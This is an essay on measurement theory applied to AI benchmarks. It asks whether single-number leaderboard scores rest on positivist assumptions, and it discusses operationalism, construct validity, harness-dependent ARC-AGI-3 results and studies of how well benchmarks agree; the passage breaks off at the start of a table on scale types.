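# The critique of single-metric AI evaluation as positivist, and what measurement theory says about it

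## What the objection claims and what "positivist" means in it

AI researchers usually compare systems by running them on a shared test and reporting one number. BERT, a language model that Google announced in 2018, scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT, had scored 72.8. Someone who sees those scores on a leaderboard (a public table that ranks systems by score) will probably conclude that BERT understands English better than GPT, that it does so by 7.7 points, and that a model scoring 85 would understand more still. Many researchers distrust these inferences, and some call the thinking behind them positivist. They object that it treats understanding as a quantity that already exists in the system and that a test only has to measure.

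A benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule, called the metric, for scoring a system's answers. The number the metric produces is the score. GLUE has nine tasks and what its makers call a "single number target metric", which is an unweighted average of the task scores, as Campolo notes in *State-of-the-Art* (2025).

A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from test results. *Teaching Software Metrology* (Ralph, Kuutila and colleagues, 2024) contrasts constructs with things that can be counted, such as ducks on a pond. The morale of a software team is harder to measure, because a questionnaire about morale may pick up general wellbeing instead, and nobody could tell from the answers alone. Language understanding is also a construct, and most of the dispute is about inferring it from the score of 80.5.

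### Four claims

The objection contains four claims. Critics tend to make them together, but evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

1. A procedure takes the place of a concept. Researchers wanted to know about language understanding, wrote a test for it, and now use the phrase to mean performance on the test.
2. People read the score as a kind of quantity it is not. Subtracting 72.8 from 80.5 gives 7.7, but the result is informative only if a point near the bottom of the scale stands for as much understanding as a point near the top.
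3. Several qualities end up on one line. A model may be good at spotting paraphrases and poor at judging whether one sentence follows from another. An average ranks it against a model with the opposite strengths as if the two differed only in amount.
4. Optimising the number damages what it stood for. Once teams choose and train models to raise a GLUE score, the score may climb while understanding stays where it was, an instance of what economists know as Goodhart's law.

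A benchmark could measure its construct well and still support only a ranking. A sound scale with a single dimension could stop measuring well once careers and money depend on it. These problems also call for different evidence. To find out whether a procedure has displaced a concept, researchers compare the test with other signs of the same ability. Whether abilities fit on one line depends largely on whether scores on different tasks rise and fall together. Damage from optimisation shows only over time, when the score diverges from an independent check. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 critical publications from 2014 to 2024 and similarly treats weak construct validity, narrow scope and the gaming of results as distinct but interlinked problems.

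### Comte, the Vienna Circle and the loose sense

The phrase "positivist critique" can mislead, because it refers here to a critique of positivism, not a critique by positivists. The word "positivism" has also meant at least three different things.

Auguste Comte made "positivism" the name of a philosophy in the 1830s. He wanted the study of society to follow the natural sciences by observing facts and finding the laws that govern them, and he held that human thought passes through a theological and a metaphysical stage before it reaches the "positive" one. Crabtree (2024), in *H is for Human and How (Not) To Evaluate Qualitative Research*, treats Émile Durkheim's study of suicide (1897) as the first real attempt to carry out this plan. Durkheim compared suicide rates in eleven countries over three periods, found that each society had its own characteristic rate, and inferred that social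 forces acting on individuals must produce it. The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey had already objected to Comte in 1883. He argued that human conduct makes sense only from inside the history and institutions that shape it, and that regularities modelled on those of physics leave out this context. Crabtree gives the example of a signpost, which means something only to people who already know about roads, footpaths and travel.

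The logical positivists were a different group, which included Moritz Schlick, Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap and met in Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s. They hoped to unify the sciences by separating what logic contributes to knowledge from what observation contributes (*The Arc of the Data Scientific Universe*, 2021). Their best-known doctrine, in the version given by *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024), was that a sentence about the world is meaningful only if observation can verify it or if it follows logically from observations that can be verified. Operationalism, the doctrine that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it, is closely related. The movement's own monograph series published two of the most influential attacks on the programme, by Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn (*Empirical Software Engineering*, 2018). Philosophers of science had begun to abandon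 logical positivism by the 1960s, although *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) finds vestiges of it in economics and computer science.

Most critics of AI evaluation have neither Comte nor Vienna in mind. In social science and computing, "positivist" usually means someone who assumes that the thing under study, social matters included, has one objective value that neutral measurement can record. Crabtree applies the word to reviewers in human-computer interaction who demand larger samples, counts of themes and agreement scores from interview studies. Few of them would call themselves positivists, or could say what the word means. Crabtree thinks they practise it anyway, out of training and habit. (Crabtree is an interested party: a journal had turned down one of Crabtree's own studies, and an anonymous reviewer complained that it rested on interviews with five people.)

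Something like this assumption has defenders in AI. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, a 2025 survey, says a key tenet of benchmarking is that, under constant test conditions, researchers can attribute differences between systems' responses to the systems' intrinsic characteristics. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds that scoring by metric brings rigour because it removes the ambiguity of human judgment, which the Turing test did not. But its position is much more careful than the view critics attack, because it treats benchmarks as proxies for performance in the world and says researchers should check how well the proxies track it.

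*On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers* (Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis, 2024) comes closer to the philosophers' usage. It accuses computational linguistics of "a wildly exaggerated version of positivism" and then of failing to live up to it. Positivists wanted observation to test theories, but the field now tests models that make no claims about language, so a poor score doesn't show that any such claim is wrong. As evidence, the paper counts the experimental results in the tables of the 50 most-cited papers of each year. Three quarters of recent papers contain between 100 and 300 numbers, and the rest contain up to 1,000. These counts show that the field favors quantification, but they are little evidence that it favors a single number.

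### Where critics make the charge

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the most exact statement of the objection. It sets out what a person has to assume to judge a model's fitness for a real use by its accuracy on a test set, and presents these assumptions as a chain of approximations. X stands for the model's inputs, Ŷ for its predictions and Y for the "ground truth", the answers that count as correct. The ecosystem is the people and other technology around the model.

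| What the evaluator estimates | What the step assumes |
|---|---|
| Understand(Model + Ecosystem) | Nothing yet: this is the question a user of the model needs answered |
| Utility(Model + Ecosystem) | Only consequences matter |
| Utility(Ŷ, X, Y) | Inputs, predictions and correct answers capture the whole setting |
| Utility(Ŷ, Y) | Inputs stop mattering once the model has made its prediction |
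| E[Utility(ŷ, y)] | Each outcome has a numerical value, and it makes sense to average these values across people |
| P(ŷ = y) | All errors are equally bad |
| P(ŷ′ = y′) | The test items represent the setting of use |

The last row is accuracy on the test data. Writing Y = y assumes that the item has a single, knowable correct answer, and Hutchinson and colleagues argue that anyone who assumes this about a social phenomenon has implicitly taken a positivist stance on knowledge. They contrast this with the anthropologists' view that knowledge depends on culture and requires interpretation. Suppose five people label an online comment and three of them find it offensive. A common procedure records "offensive" as the truth, and a model that agrees with the other two is marked wrong. There is then little reason to ask whether the labels capture offensiveness, which is why Hutchinson and colleagues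 add that the stance plays down construct validity.

The argument applies only to labels for social phenomena, and many labels describe other things. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025) accepts ordinary metrics for questions such as whether a generated image shows a landmark correctly, but objects to them for cultural norms and relations of power. Using a single label also doesn't commit an evaluator to a theory of knowledge, because the evaluator may treat it as a factual record of what most annotators said. The charge of positivism applies when the evaluator reports agreement with the annotators as correctness.

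Hutchinson and colleagues also reviewed 200 papers from leading conferences between 2017 and 2021, half in natural language processing and half in computer vision. Accuracy was the most common kind of metric, reported in 76 of the 195 papers that evaluated a model. In 175 papers, the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, which is seldom true in applications. Only 31 papers reported whether differences between systems were statistically significant, and only 26 gave any error bars. None of the 73 papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference, reported significance. Papers rarely broke results down by subgroup, and the team found no fairness analyses.

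These figures are good evidence of narrow testing and neglected uncertainty, but weaker evidence of positivism. The team read publications without interviewing the people who wrote them, a limitation it acknowledges, and many of the papers reported more than one metric. The team also offers a more charitable explanation, which is that a researcher comparing two learning algorithms has good reason to hold the test fixed and leave out the setting. The problem arises when a hospital or school uses the same number to choose a model.

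*The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews, 2025) criticises a related idea, the "theory-free ideal", which holds that science should minimise or even eliminate theoretical input. Andrews accepts the more modest rule that researchers should not let prior beliefs settle a result in advance, but the full ideal is impossible to meet. To treat several events as instances of one phenomenon, a scientist already needs a concept of that phenomenon. To measure it, the scientist must assume that numbers can represent it and decide whether it comes in categories, in an order or in amounts. People who deny making these choices still make them, but without examining them.

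Andrews's cases come from the use of machine learning in science. Biologists who study gene activity use software that reduces data with hundreds of thousands of dimensions to a two-dimensional picture, and they recommend it partly because it needs so little human input. When Tara Chari and Lior Pachter ran such software on a shape they already knew, the picture hid the shape and showed groupings that did not exist. DeepMind, by contrast, built biological knowledge into the data, architecture and training objective of AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein structures. AlphaFold 2's results in the CASP14 prediction contest were intelligible because they could be compared with experimentally determined structures.

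None of this is about leaderboards, but the point about measurement applies to them too. Anyone who builds a benchmark has already decided what the ability consists of and what kind of number suits it. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) argues that benchmarks turn unstated theoretical assumptions into tests, and that these assumptions then determine which capabilities the field accepts as real.

### Whether the label fits

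Carnap, a logical positivist, thought that scientists have to introduce quantitative concepts by laying down rules, so the picture of a scientist reading numbers off nature describes the logical positivists poorly. His *Philosophical Foundations of Physics* (1966) distinguishes concepts that classify (warm), compare (warmer than) and quantify (20 degrees), and gives five rules for introducing the last kind. For temperature, the rules are roughly these. Equally warm bodies get the same number, and a warmer body gets a higher one. A reproducible state, such as freezing water, gets the value zero, and a second, such as boiling water, gets another fixed value. The fifth rule specifies when two differences in temperature are equal, for instance when they make a column of mercury expand by the same volume. Another liquid would give a somewhat different scale, so the numbers depend partly on a choice,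 which scientists defend by the simplicity of the laws it lets them state. By this standard an accuracy score is incomplete, because it has a zero and a maximum but nobody has laid down a rule for when two gaps between scores amount to equal differences in understanding.

Carl Hempel, a Berlin ally of the Vienna Circle, thought a scientific concept needed more than rules for measuring it. In *Fundamentals of Concept Formation in Empirical Science* (1952), he invents a quantity called "hage", which is a person's height in millimetres multiplied by their age in years. Anyone can measure hage precisely and get the same result as everyone else, but it has no scientific use because no general laws connect it with anything else about a person. This makes hage a very good example for critics of benchmark averages.

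Ralph and colleagues argue that construct validity was never a positivist standard, because positivists took observation to be unproblematic and assumed that measures were valid. They attribute it instead to realism, the view that the unobservable structures science postulates really exist. This historical claim is too sweeping. Hempel plainly did not think that a precise procedure was enough, and Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, the psychologists who introduced construct validity in 1955, drew on the logical empiricists for their account of theoretical terms.

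Still, the mention of realism exposes a confusion in the AI debate, where "positivist" covers two opposite mistakes. One is operationalism, in which an evaluator holds that language understanding is nothing beyond performance on GLUE and so denies that there is any hidden attribute to find. The other is careless realism, in which an evaluator believes in the hidden attribute but trusts the GLUE score too far as a measure of how much of it a model has. Hutchinson and colleagues are mostly describing careless realism when they object to a "true" value that is singular and knowable. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) makes the same objection without using the word "positivist" when it faults early benchmarks for treating scores as transparent evidence of intelligence or reasoning.

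Of the four claims, the claim that a procedure has replaced a concept depends most on the label "positivist", since operationalists recommended more or less that. Even so, a critic can show that a particular test doesn't measure what its makers say it does without appealing to philosophy. The claim that people misread what kind of quantity a score is doesn't depend on the label, and Carnap's rules support it. Whether several abilities can be placed on a single scale is partly a statistical question and partly a question about what people value, and a convinced positivist could answer no. The claim that optimisation causes damage can be checked by ordinary observation. Some of the critiques also hold that offence, or the meaning of an image within a culture, has no single correct value for even a well-built metric to approach, and this further claim does depend on the loose sense of positivism.

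## From a concept to a test

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, gave the classic statement of operationalism in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). Einstein had shown that physicists spoke of distant events happening "at the same time" without having specified how anyone could find out, and Bridgman wanted to prevent similar surprises. He proposed that a concept means nothing more than a set of operations. Length, for example, is what people find by laying a rigid rod along an object repeatedly and counting how many times it fits. Nobody can lay rods to a star, so astronomers work out distances from angles and light. Bridgman concluded that astronomers are, strictly speaking, using a different concept of length.

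The psychologist Edwin Boring had made a similar claim four years earlier, when he wrote in a magazine article that intelligence is what the tests test. He admitted that the definition was narrow and expected further research to extend it, though people now quote it mostly to make fun of psychologists.

The standard objection to operationalism is that it makes every change of procedure produce a new concept. Mercury and alcohol thermometers would measure different things, and a psychologist who replaced a badly worded question on an intelligence test would begin studying a different kind of intelligence. Nobody could call a test inaccurate, because there would be nothing beyond its results to check them against. Bridgman accepted much of this. As a practical concession, he let physicists use one name for two procedures as long as the results agreed wherever both could be tried, but this doesn't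 explain why they agree. Most people would say that the two thermometers agree because both respond to temperature.

### Two scores for one model

GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, received two scores on the same day on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the system must work out for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that shows a model the state of the game, passes on its moves and determines what it remembers between them. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work. The higher score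 cost about $19,000 to obtain, and the lower score about $26,000.

The difference in reasoning effort between the two runs doesn't explain the gap either. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra got the lower score with reasoning effort set to maximum, and still reached 96.7% on the adapter with it set to none.

A strict operationalist would say that these are two concepts, each with a correct score. That distinction would have prevented a mistake. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage made the same comparison.

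But operationalism can't make sense of the argument OpenAI and ARC Prize had about Sol in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported much better results for Sol with a harness that kept its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3% and explains that the official harness had discarded Sol's reasoning after each action. OpenAI reportedly used the public set of games, so the 38.3% and the official 7.8% are not strictly comparable. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that harnesses built for the benchmark are not allowed, but that general settings available to all of a company's customers are fair if the company reports them along with the cost.

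Both sides assumed that a harness can understate or overstate something, and their dispute makes sense only if that something is distinct from the procedure. They were less clear about what it is. Someone measuring how well a system learns from experience has good reason to avoid a harness that keeps erasing the experience, while someone comparing models from several companies has good reason to give them all the same harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. This is true of one procedure, but whether it is true of any ability depends on which ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

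### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl's account of construct validity (1955) offers an alternative. It explains how a researcher could check a test of something like anxiety, for which no agreed standard exists. They argued that a construct gets its meaning from a network of lawful relations that connect it with other constructs and with things people can observe. Hempel's "hage" belongs to no such network. A test has construct validity to the extent that its results behave as the network predicts. If they don't, the fault may lie in the test or in the theory, and the researcher has to find out which.

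Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, describes what this would require of a "reasoning" benchmark. ("Nomological" means "concerning laws".) The researcher has to set out the network before writing any questions, and Freiesleben suggests borrowing one from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. Reasoning covers inductive tasks such as continuing a sequence of numbers, deductive ones such as syllogisms, and planning. It should also correlate in particular ways with working memory, processing speed and other broad capabilities. The researcher would build and check a test for each narrow task, combine the tests, and then see whether the expected correlations appear. On this account,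 a set of school maths problems would not qualify as a reasoning benchmark, because it leaves out too much of what reasoning includes.

The theory describes people and may not fit language models. Freiesleben concedes that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in language models than in people, but would still start from the human theory, because people who hear that a model "reasons" will expect of it what they expect of a person who reasons.

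Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, are much more wary of this. They compare giving a human test to a language model with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, which might well produce a number. Before anyone interprets such a number, they want evidence of measurement invariance. Let X stand for the answers to a test, ξ for the amount of the trait a test-taker has, and g for the group the test-taker belongs to. The test is invariant if

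F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every level y, where F is the distribution of answers. In words, two test-takers with the same amount of the trait must have the same chances of giving each answer, whether they are people or models.

Similar average scores don't establish this. Suppose a model answers 4 on a five-point scale to every item in a personality questionnaire. It scores 4 for "I am talkative" and 2 for "I am quiet", which is reverse-scored, so it averages 3. The human averages that Sühr and colleagues cite lie between 2.89 and 3.66. A model that ignored the questions could therefore score like an average person.

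In 2004, the Dutch psychologist Denny Borsboom proposed a simpler and more demanding account, in which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets this standard because heat makes its mercury expand. Correlation alone is not enough. Taller people tend to get higher readings on a bathroom scale, but the scale does not measure height.

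By Borsboom's standard, the maker of a reasoning benchmark would need to show that reasoning ability exists inside the models, that models differ in how much of it they have, and that these differences cause the differences in their scores. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside a model, could in principle look for this ability. They might find a component, strengthen or disable it, and see whether scores change on reasoning questions but not on others. But Freiesleben notes that they have so far identified mechanisms mainly for narrow concepts and tasks, such as particular places or adding numbers.

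For this reason Freiesleben prefers the network account, and adds that people can usefully describe a model's behaviour as reasoning without settling what produces it. Such descriptions do seem useful, but Borsboom could agree and still deny that anyone had measured anything. Borsboom also objects that psychologists rarely have a theory rich enough to define a term by its relations alone. Freiesleben replies that a researcher can give a model far more tests than any person would sit through. More tests would produce more correlations but would not by themselves explain them, and Cronbach and Meehl's networks were supposed to consist of laws.

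The two accounts suggest different ways to investigate Astra's scores. Someone who followed Cronbach and Meehl would score many models on both harnesses and see which ranking agrees better with other tests of learning in unfamiliar settings. Someone who followed Borsboom would begin with the fact that the same model produced both scores, so that no difference in the model can have caused a gap of 37 points. Anyone who reports either figure as Astra's ability therefore has to decide whether the harness is part of Astra. (A third account, from Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, asks whether a particular interpretation of a score is justified, and leads to what psychologists call validity arguments.)

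### The missing definition

*Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes in more practical terms how to get from a concept to a number. It adapts a four-level scheme by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier: the background concept, the systematized concept, the measurement instrument and the measurements. Its main example is a team that wants to know how much demeaning text about social groups a chatbot produces.

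The background concept is everything people might mean by demeaning a group, including conflicting meanings. The team narrows this to a systematized concept, an explicit definition that connects the idea with something observable. It chooses the groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It then uses research in sociolinguistics and social psychology to list linguistic patterns, such as likening a group to animals, objects or a disease. The extent of demeaning text in an output is the number of times these patterns occur. If the chatbot compares older people to worn-out furniture and then to cattle, the output scores 2.

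The team builds an instrument only at this stage. It has to decide who will do the counting. Members of the groups may notice things that sociolinguists miss, while crowdworkers cost less but need more training. The team also has to write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a procedure for adding up the counts. It then applies the instrument to a sample of the chatbot's outputs to get the measurements.

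The levels should be kept apart because they go wrong in different ways, and different people can spot the errors. A disabled person reading the definition might object that it leaves out the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". This is a fault in the systematized concept, and more careful counting would not fix it. An auditor might find a bug that drops one of the patterns from the total, which is a fault in the instrument. Someone who saw only the final score could not tell which fault had occurred, and the disabled reader would have had little chance to object if the definition existed only as code and annotator instructions.

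Machine-learning researchers usually skip the systematized concept. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two popular benchmarks for stereotyping. Both define stereotypes in general terms and then go straight to collecting examples from crowdworkers, who had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. Mathematical benchmarks do somewhat better, but they start from different ideas of what is being tested. The MATH paper refers to problem-solving abilities, and the FrontierMath paper to what AI might contribute to research. Other researchers have found that scores on some mathematical tests correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, although that frequency should have nothing to do with reasoning.

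A team that skips the definition becomes operationalist without meaning to, because its test ends up defining the concept. Boring said openly that he was letting the tests define intelligence, but a benchmark's users may assume that the test follows an existing definition. Writing a definition won't end disagreement about a contested concept, and Wallach and colleagues admit that there is no definite point at which a test becomes valid enough. They ask for stronger evidence when more depends on the result.

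### General benchmarks and the values in a concept

Defining the concept is especially hard for benchmarks presented as covering an entire faculty, such as GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no dataset can measure such a general capability. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

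GLUE's makers found its tasks by informally asking colleagues for suggestions. They received 30 and discarded many for practical reasons, such as licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for models to improve. In all the remaining tasks, a model has to classify an English sentence or pair of sentences. None systematically tests pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people mean. Raji and colleagues make a similar case against ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that became the standard test of object recognition. Its makers took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words compiled for other purposes. In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Other researchers found that searching in Hindi would have produced very different pictures of a wedding, or even of a spice.

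These facts support two objections, and I think the weaker one is better. It is that GLUE and ImageNet are poor samples of language and vision because nobody defined what they were meant to sample.

Raji and colleagues also hold that better sampling could not help, since every dataset is finite and reflects somebody's point of view. But school exams are finite too, and a well-chosen set of questions can still support a conclusion about a whole syllabus. "Language understanding" has no syllabus, so the makers of a benchmark have to define what it covers before they can claim to represent it. Raji and colleagues recommend reserving benchmarks for concrete tasks with a clear scope, such as speech recognition and translation, for which researchers first developed the practice. For broader abilities, they suggest other methods, including error analysis and systematically designed test items.

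Writing the syllabus means deciding which abilities matter, and Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Making Intelligence*, argue that nobody can do this without relying on values. They start from the observation that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that describes and evaluates at once. To call someone open-minded is to say something about how they behave and also to praise them, and "intelligent" works the same way. ("Thick evaluation", which records context and local meaning, is a separate idea.)

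Some psychologists have tried to avoid this problem by replacing intelligence with the general factor, a quantity that statisticians extract from the correlations among test scores. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that this settles little, because the factor depends on which tests people chose to include and doesn't show which narrower abilities deserve study or why anyone should care about the result. The same choices arise in AI. HELM, a large benchmark of language models, includes a task on detecting toxic text, which GLUE lacks. HELM's makers openly present their selection as a judgment about which uses of language models matter to society.

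Values also affect how much evidence a test needs. If a mistaken score could do serious harm, its users should demand stronger evidence before relying on it, and judging how serious the harm would be is an ethical question. Even choosing what a score should predict involves values. Psychologists check IQ tests against school results, health and careers because people care about these things.

Once a team has decided to count comparisons with animals, the number a chatbot produces is still a question of fact. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li allow for a limited kind of neutrality. Their argument counts against the loosely positivist idea that the concept comes ready-made, and it gives people who disagree with a benchmark's priorities a reason to ask who set them.

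### How often benchmark makers offer evidence

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked at how benchmark makers handle these questions in practice. They started with 46,114 papers, mostly recent, from six leading conferences in machine learning and natural language processing. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. They then used GPT-4o mini to screen out irrelevant papers, which left 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

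Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence that the benchmark had construct validity. While 78.2% defined what they were measuring, the reviewers judged nearly half of these definitions to be contested. In 61.2% of cases the phenomenon was a composite of several abilities, which Bean and colleagues recommend scoring separately. About 39% of the papers relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever items were easy to get. This can subtly distort a test. For example, an exam that forbids calculators will use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on a benchmark that reuses its questions is weak evidence of how the model copes with larger numbers. Just 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

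The reviewers accepted quite modest evidence, such as an argument that a benchmark's tasks resembled real programming work, so 53.4% is probably a generous figure. Cronbach and Meehl would have wanted to see how the scores relate to other measures, but only 35.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena. The review recorded what authors reported and did not check whether their benchmarks work, so a paper that offers no evidence may still describe a good test.

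GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, illustrates the difference. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school maths. Its makers wrote the problems from scratch and supplied a calculator so that slips in arithmetic would matter less. But they described the problems as useful for probing "informal reasoning" and acknowledged that some of the difficulty comes from reading comprehension, so a model could fail because it misread the question. Models also do noticeably worse on new problems of the same kind, which suggests that some had seen the originals in training. The test supports claims about school maths much better than claims about reasoning.

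Bean and colleagues note that their review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, some of which are very influential, and that the automatic screening may have discarded relevant papers. They also note that most papers had only one main reviewer. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is moderate agreement at best, so small differences between the review's percentages don't mean much.

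### Whether benchmarks with the same name agree

Reading papers can show whether benchmark makers offered evidence of validity, but the scores can also provide it. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and looked for two patterns that psychologists expect of a valid test. The first is convergent validity, which means that the test's results agree with those of other tests of the same thing. The second is discriminant validity, which means that they agree less with the results of tests of other things. For example, scores on a new anxiety questionnaire should match scores on older anxiety questionnaires better than they match scores on a vocabulary test. If they match the vocabulary scores just as well, the questionnaire may be measuring how well people read.

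Psychologists normally make these comparisons with a test that earlier research has validated. AI researchers have few or none, so Desai and colleagues compared groups of benchmarks instead. They read what each benchmark's makers said it measured and gave similar benchmarks a common label, such as "reasoning" or "bias". They used four labels for the 17 capability benchmarks and seven for the 39 safety benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, they measured how similarly the two ranked the models with a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They excluded four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose rankings seemed to depend on how models formatted their answers, which left 48.

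Scores on capability benchmarks with the same label were consistently positively correlated, but scores on safety benchmarks often weren't. For refusal (declining harmful requests), safety detection and bias, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative, so a buyer who chose the safest model on one benchmark might have rejected it based on another with the same label.

Except for summarization, the capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another, so the scores give little reason to think the two labels refer to different abilities.

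Desai and colleagues checked these results against the answers to individual questions. They predicted the answers to each pair of benchmarks twice, once assuming that a model has one ability for both and once assuming a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by the probability of ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one. For pairs with the same label, assuming separate abilities raised this probability on average by 0.012 for capability benchmarks and 0.032 for safety benchmarks. Both gains are small, but they fit the pattern in the rankings. The largest gain, 0.062, came from pairing refusal with over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests. This is reassuring because researchers created over-refusal benchmarks to catch a failing that refusal benchmarks miss.

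The way benchmarks score answers also affected how closely they agreed. Those that use a language model as the judge tended to agree with one another whatever they were supposed to measure. When Desai and colleagues estimated the effects of a shared label and a shared scoring format together, the effect of format was about twice as large (0.275 against 0.138 for label). Two bias benchmarks' gender scores also agreed less with each other than one benchmark's gender scores agreed with its own race scores. Some of what the scores have in common therefore comes from the procedure, a situation Bridgman would have recognised.

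The most striking case is BBQ, a benchmark of social bias in question answering. One item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that associates men with strength might answer John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ-accuracy, the share of right answers, were closer to their rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to those on the other bias benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.15 higher (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, yet a company could raise it by improving the model's reasoning without reducing its tendency to stereotype when a question leaves room for that.

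Desai and colleagues found a related problem with DecodingTrust-Fair, a bias benchmark that asks models to predict people's incomes and compares the predictions across race and gender. Models that ranked higher on knowledge benchmarks tended to rank lower on DecodingTrust-Fair, and this correlation was stronger than the one between DecodingTrust-Fair and other bias benchmarks. This may be because a model that knows about real inequalities predicts larger gaps between groups. The evidence is weaker than it is for BBQ, which an earlier study had already linked to reasoning. The team picked out DecodingTrust-Fair after seeing the correlations in its own data, so the significance test was not independent.

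Weak agreement doesn't prove that the safety benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues stress that their labels are broad and that the original papers often don't specify a concept precisely, so two benchmarks may disagree because they measure different and equally reasonable things. Some good measures also combine parts that need not correlate. For example, doctors assess newborns with the Apgar score, which adds up five signs that don't always correlate. The team tested only single-turn tasks that a computer could score, though the findings held for models released both before and after October 2024.

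The analysis also doesn't remove the influence of general ability, which may raise a model's scores on many benchmarks at once. BBQ-accuracy could therefore resemble the reasoning benchmarks only because stronger models do better on both. And because the bias benchmarks agree so poorly with one another, BBQ-accuracy could easily resemble the reasoning benchmarks more than it resembles them. The results, together with the gym question, are good evidence that BBQ-accuracy doesn't isolate bias. To show that it measures reasoning in particular, researchers would need to separate reasoning from general ability.

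## What kind of number a score is

Even on a perfect test of reasoning, equal gaps between scores may not represent equal differences in reasoning. Whether they do depends on what kind of number the score is.

The most developed account of the matter is the representational theory of measurement. According to IEEE's *Measurement Theory*, Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes developed it in the 1950s, and Suppes, David Krantz, Duncan Luce and Amos Tversky formalised it in a treatise of 1971. They start from relations that people can observe without using numbers. Someone with a box of rods can lay two side by side to see which is longer, and can lay two end to end to make a longer one. Write a ≿ b for "a is at least as long as b", and a ∘ b for the two rods joined. To measure length is to find a function φ that gives each rod a number so that

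φ(a) ≥ φ(b) exactly when a ≿ b, and φ(a ∘ b) = φ(a) + φ(b).

Mathematicians call a function that preserves structure in this way a homomorphism. A representation theorem gives conditions under which one exists. For rods, the ordering must be consistent (if a is at least as long as b, and b as c, then a is at least as long as c), the order of joining must make no difference, and enough copies of a short rod, joined end to end, must exceed any longer rod. A uniqueness theorem establishes how much choice remains in the numbers. With length, people can choose only the unit. Multiplying every length in inches by 2.54 gives an equally good set of numbers in centimetres, and a rod twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres.

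The Mohs scale of hardness, by contrast, ranks minerals by which can scratch which, and nothing in the scratch test corresponds to joining rods. Diamond is numbered 10 and corundum 9, but 1,000 and 9 would represent the test results equally well. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* mention other tests of hardness, such as Brinell's, that do support ratios.

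Most comparisons of AI models, like the scratch test for mineral hardness, only establish an order. Researchers can observe that one model does better than another, but they can't join two models that score 40% to make one that scores 80%. To claim more than an order, they need another way to show that differences or ratios between scores are meaningful, as joining rods end to end does for lengths.

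### Scale types and meaningful claims

In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how freely one can change the numbers without losing information. The AI examples below follow Perrier's *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Scale | Permissible changes | What survives them | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
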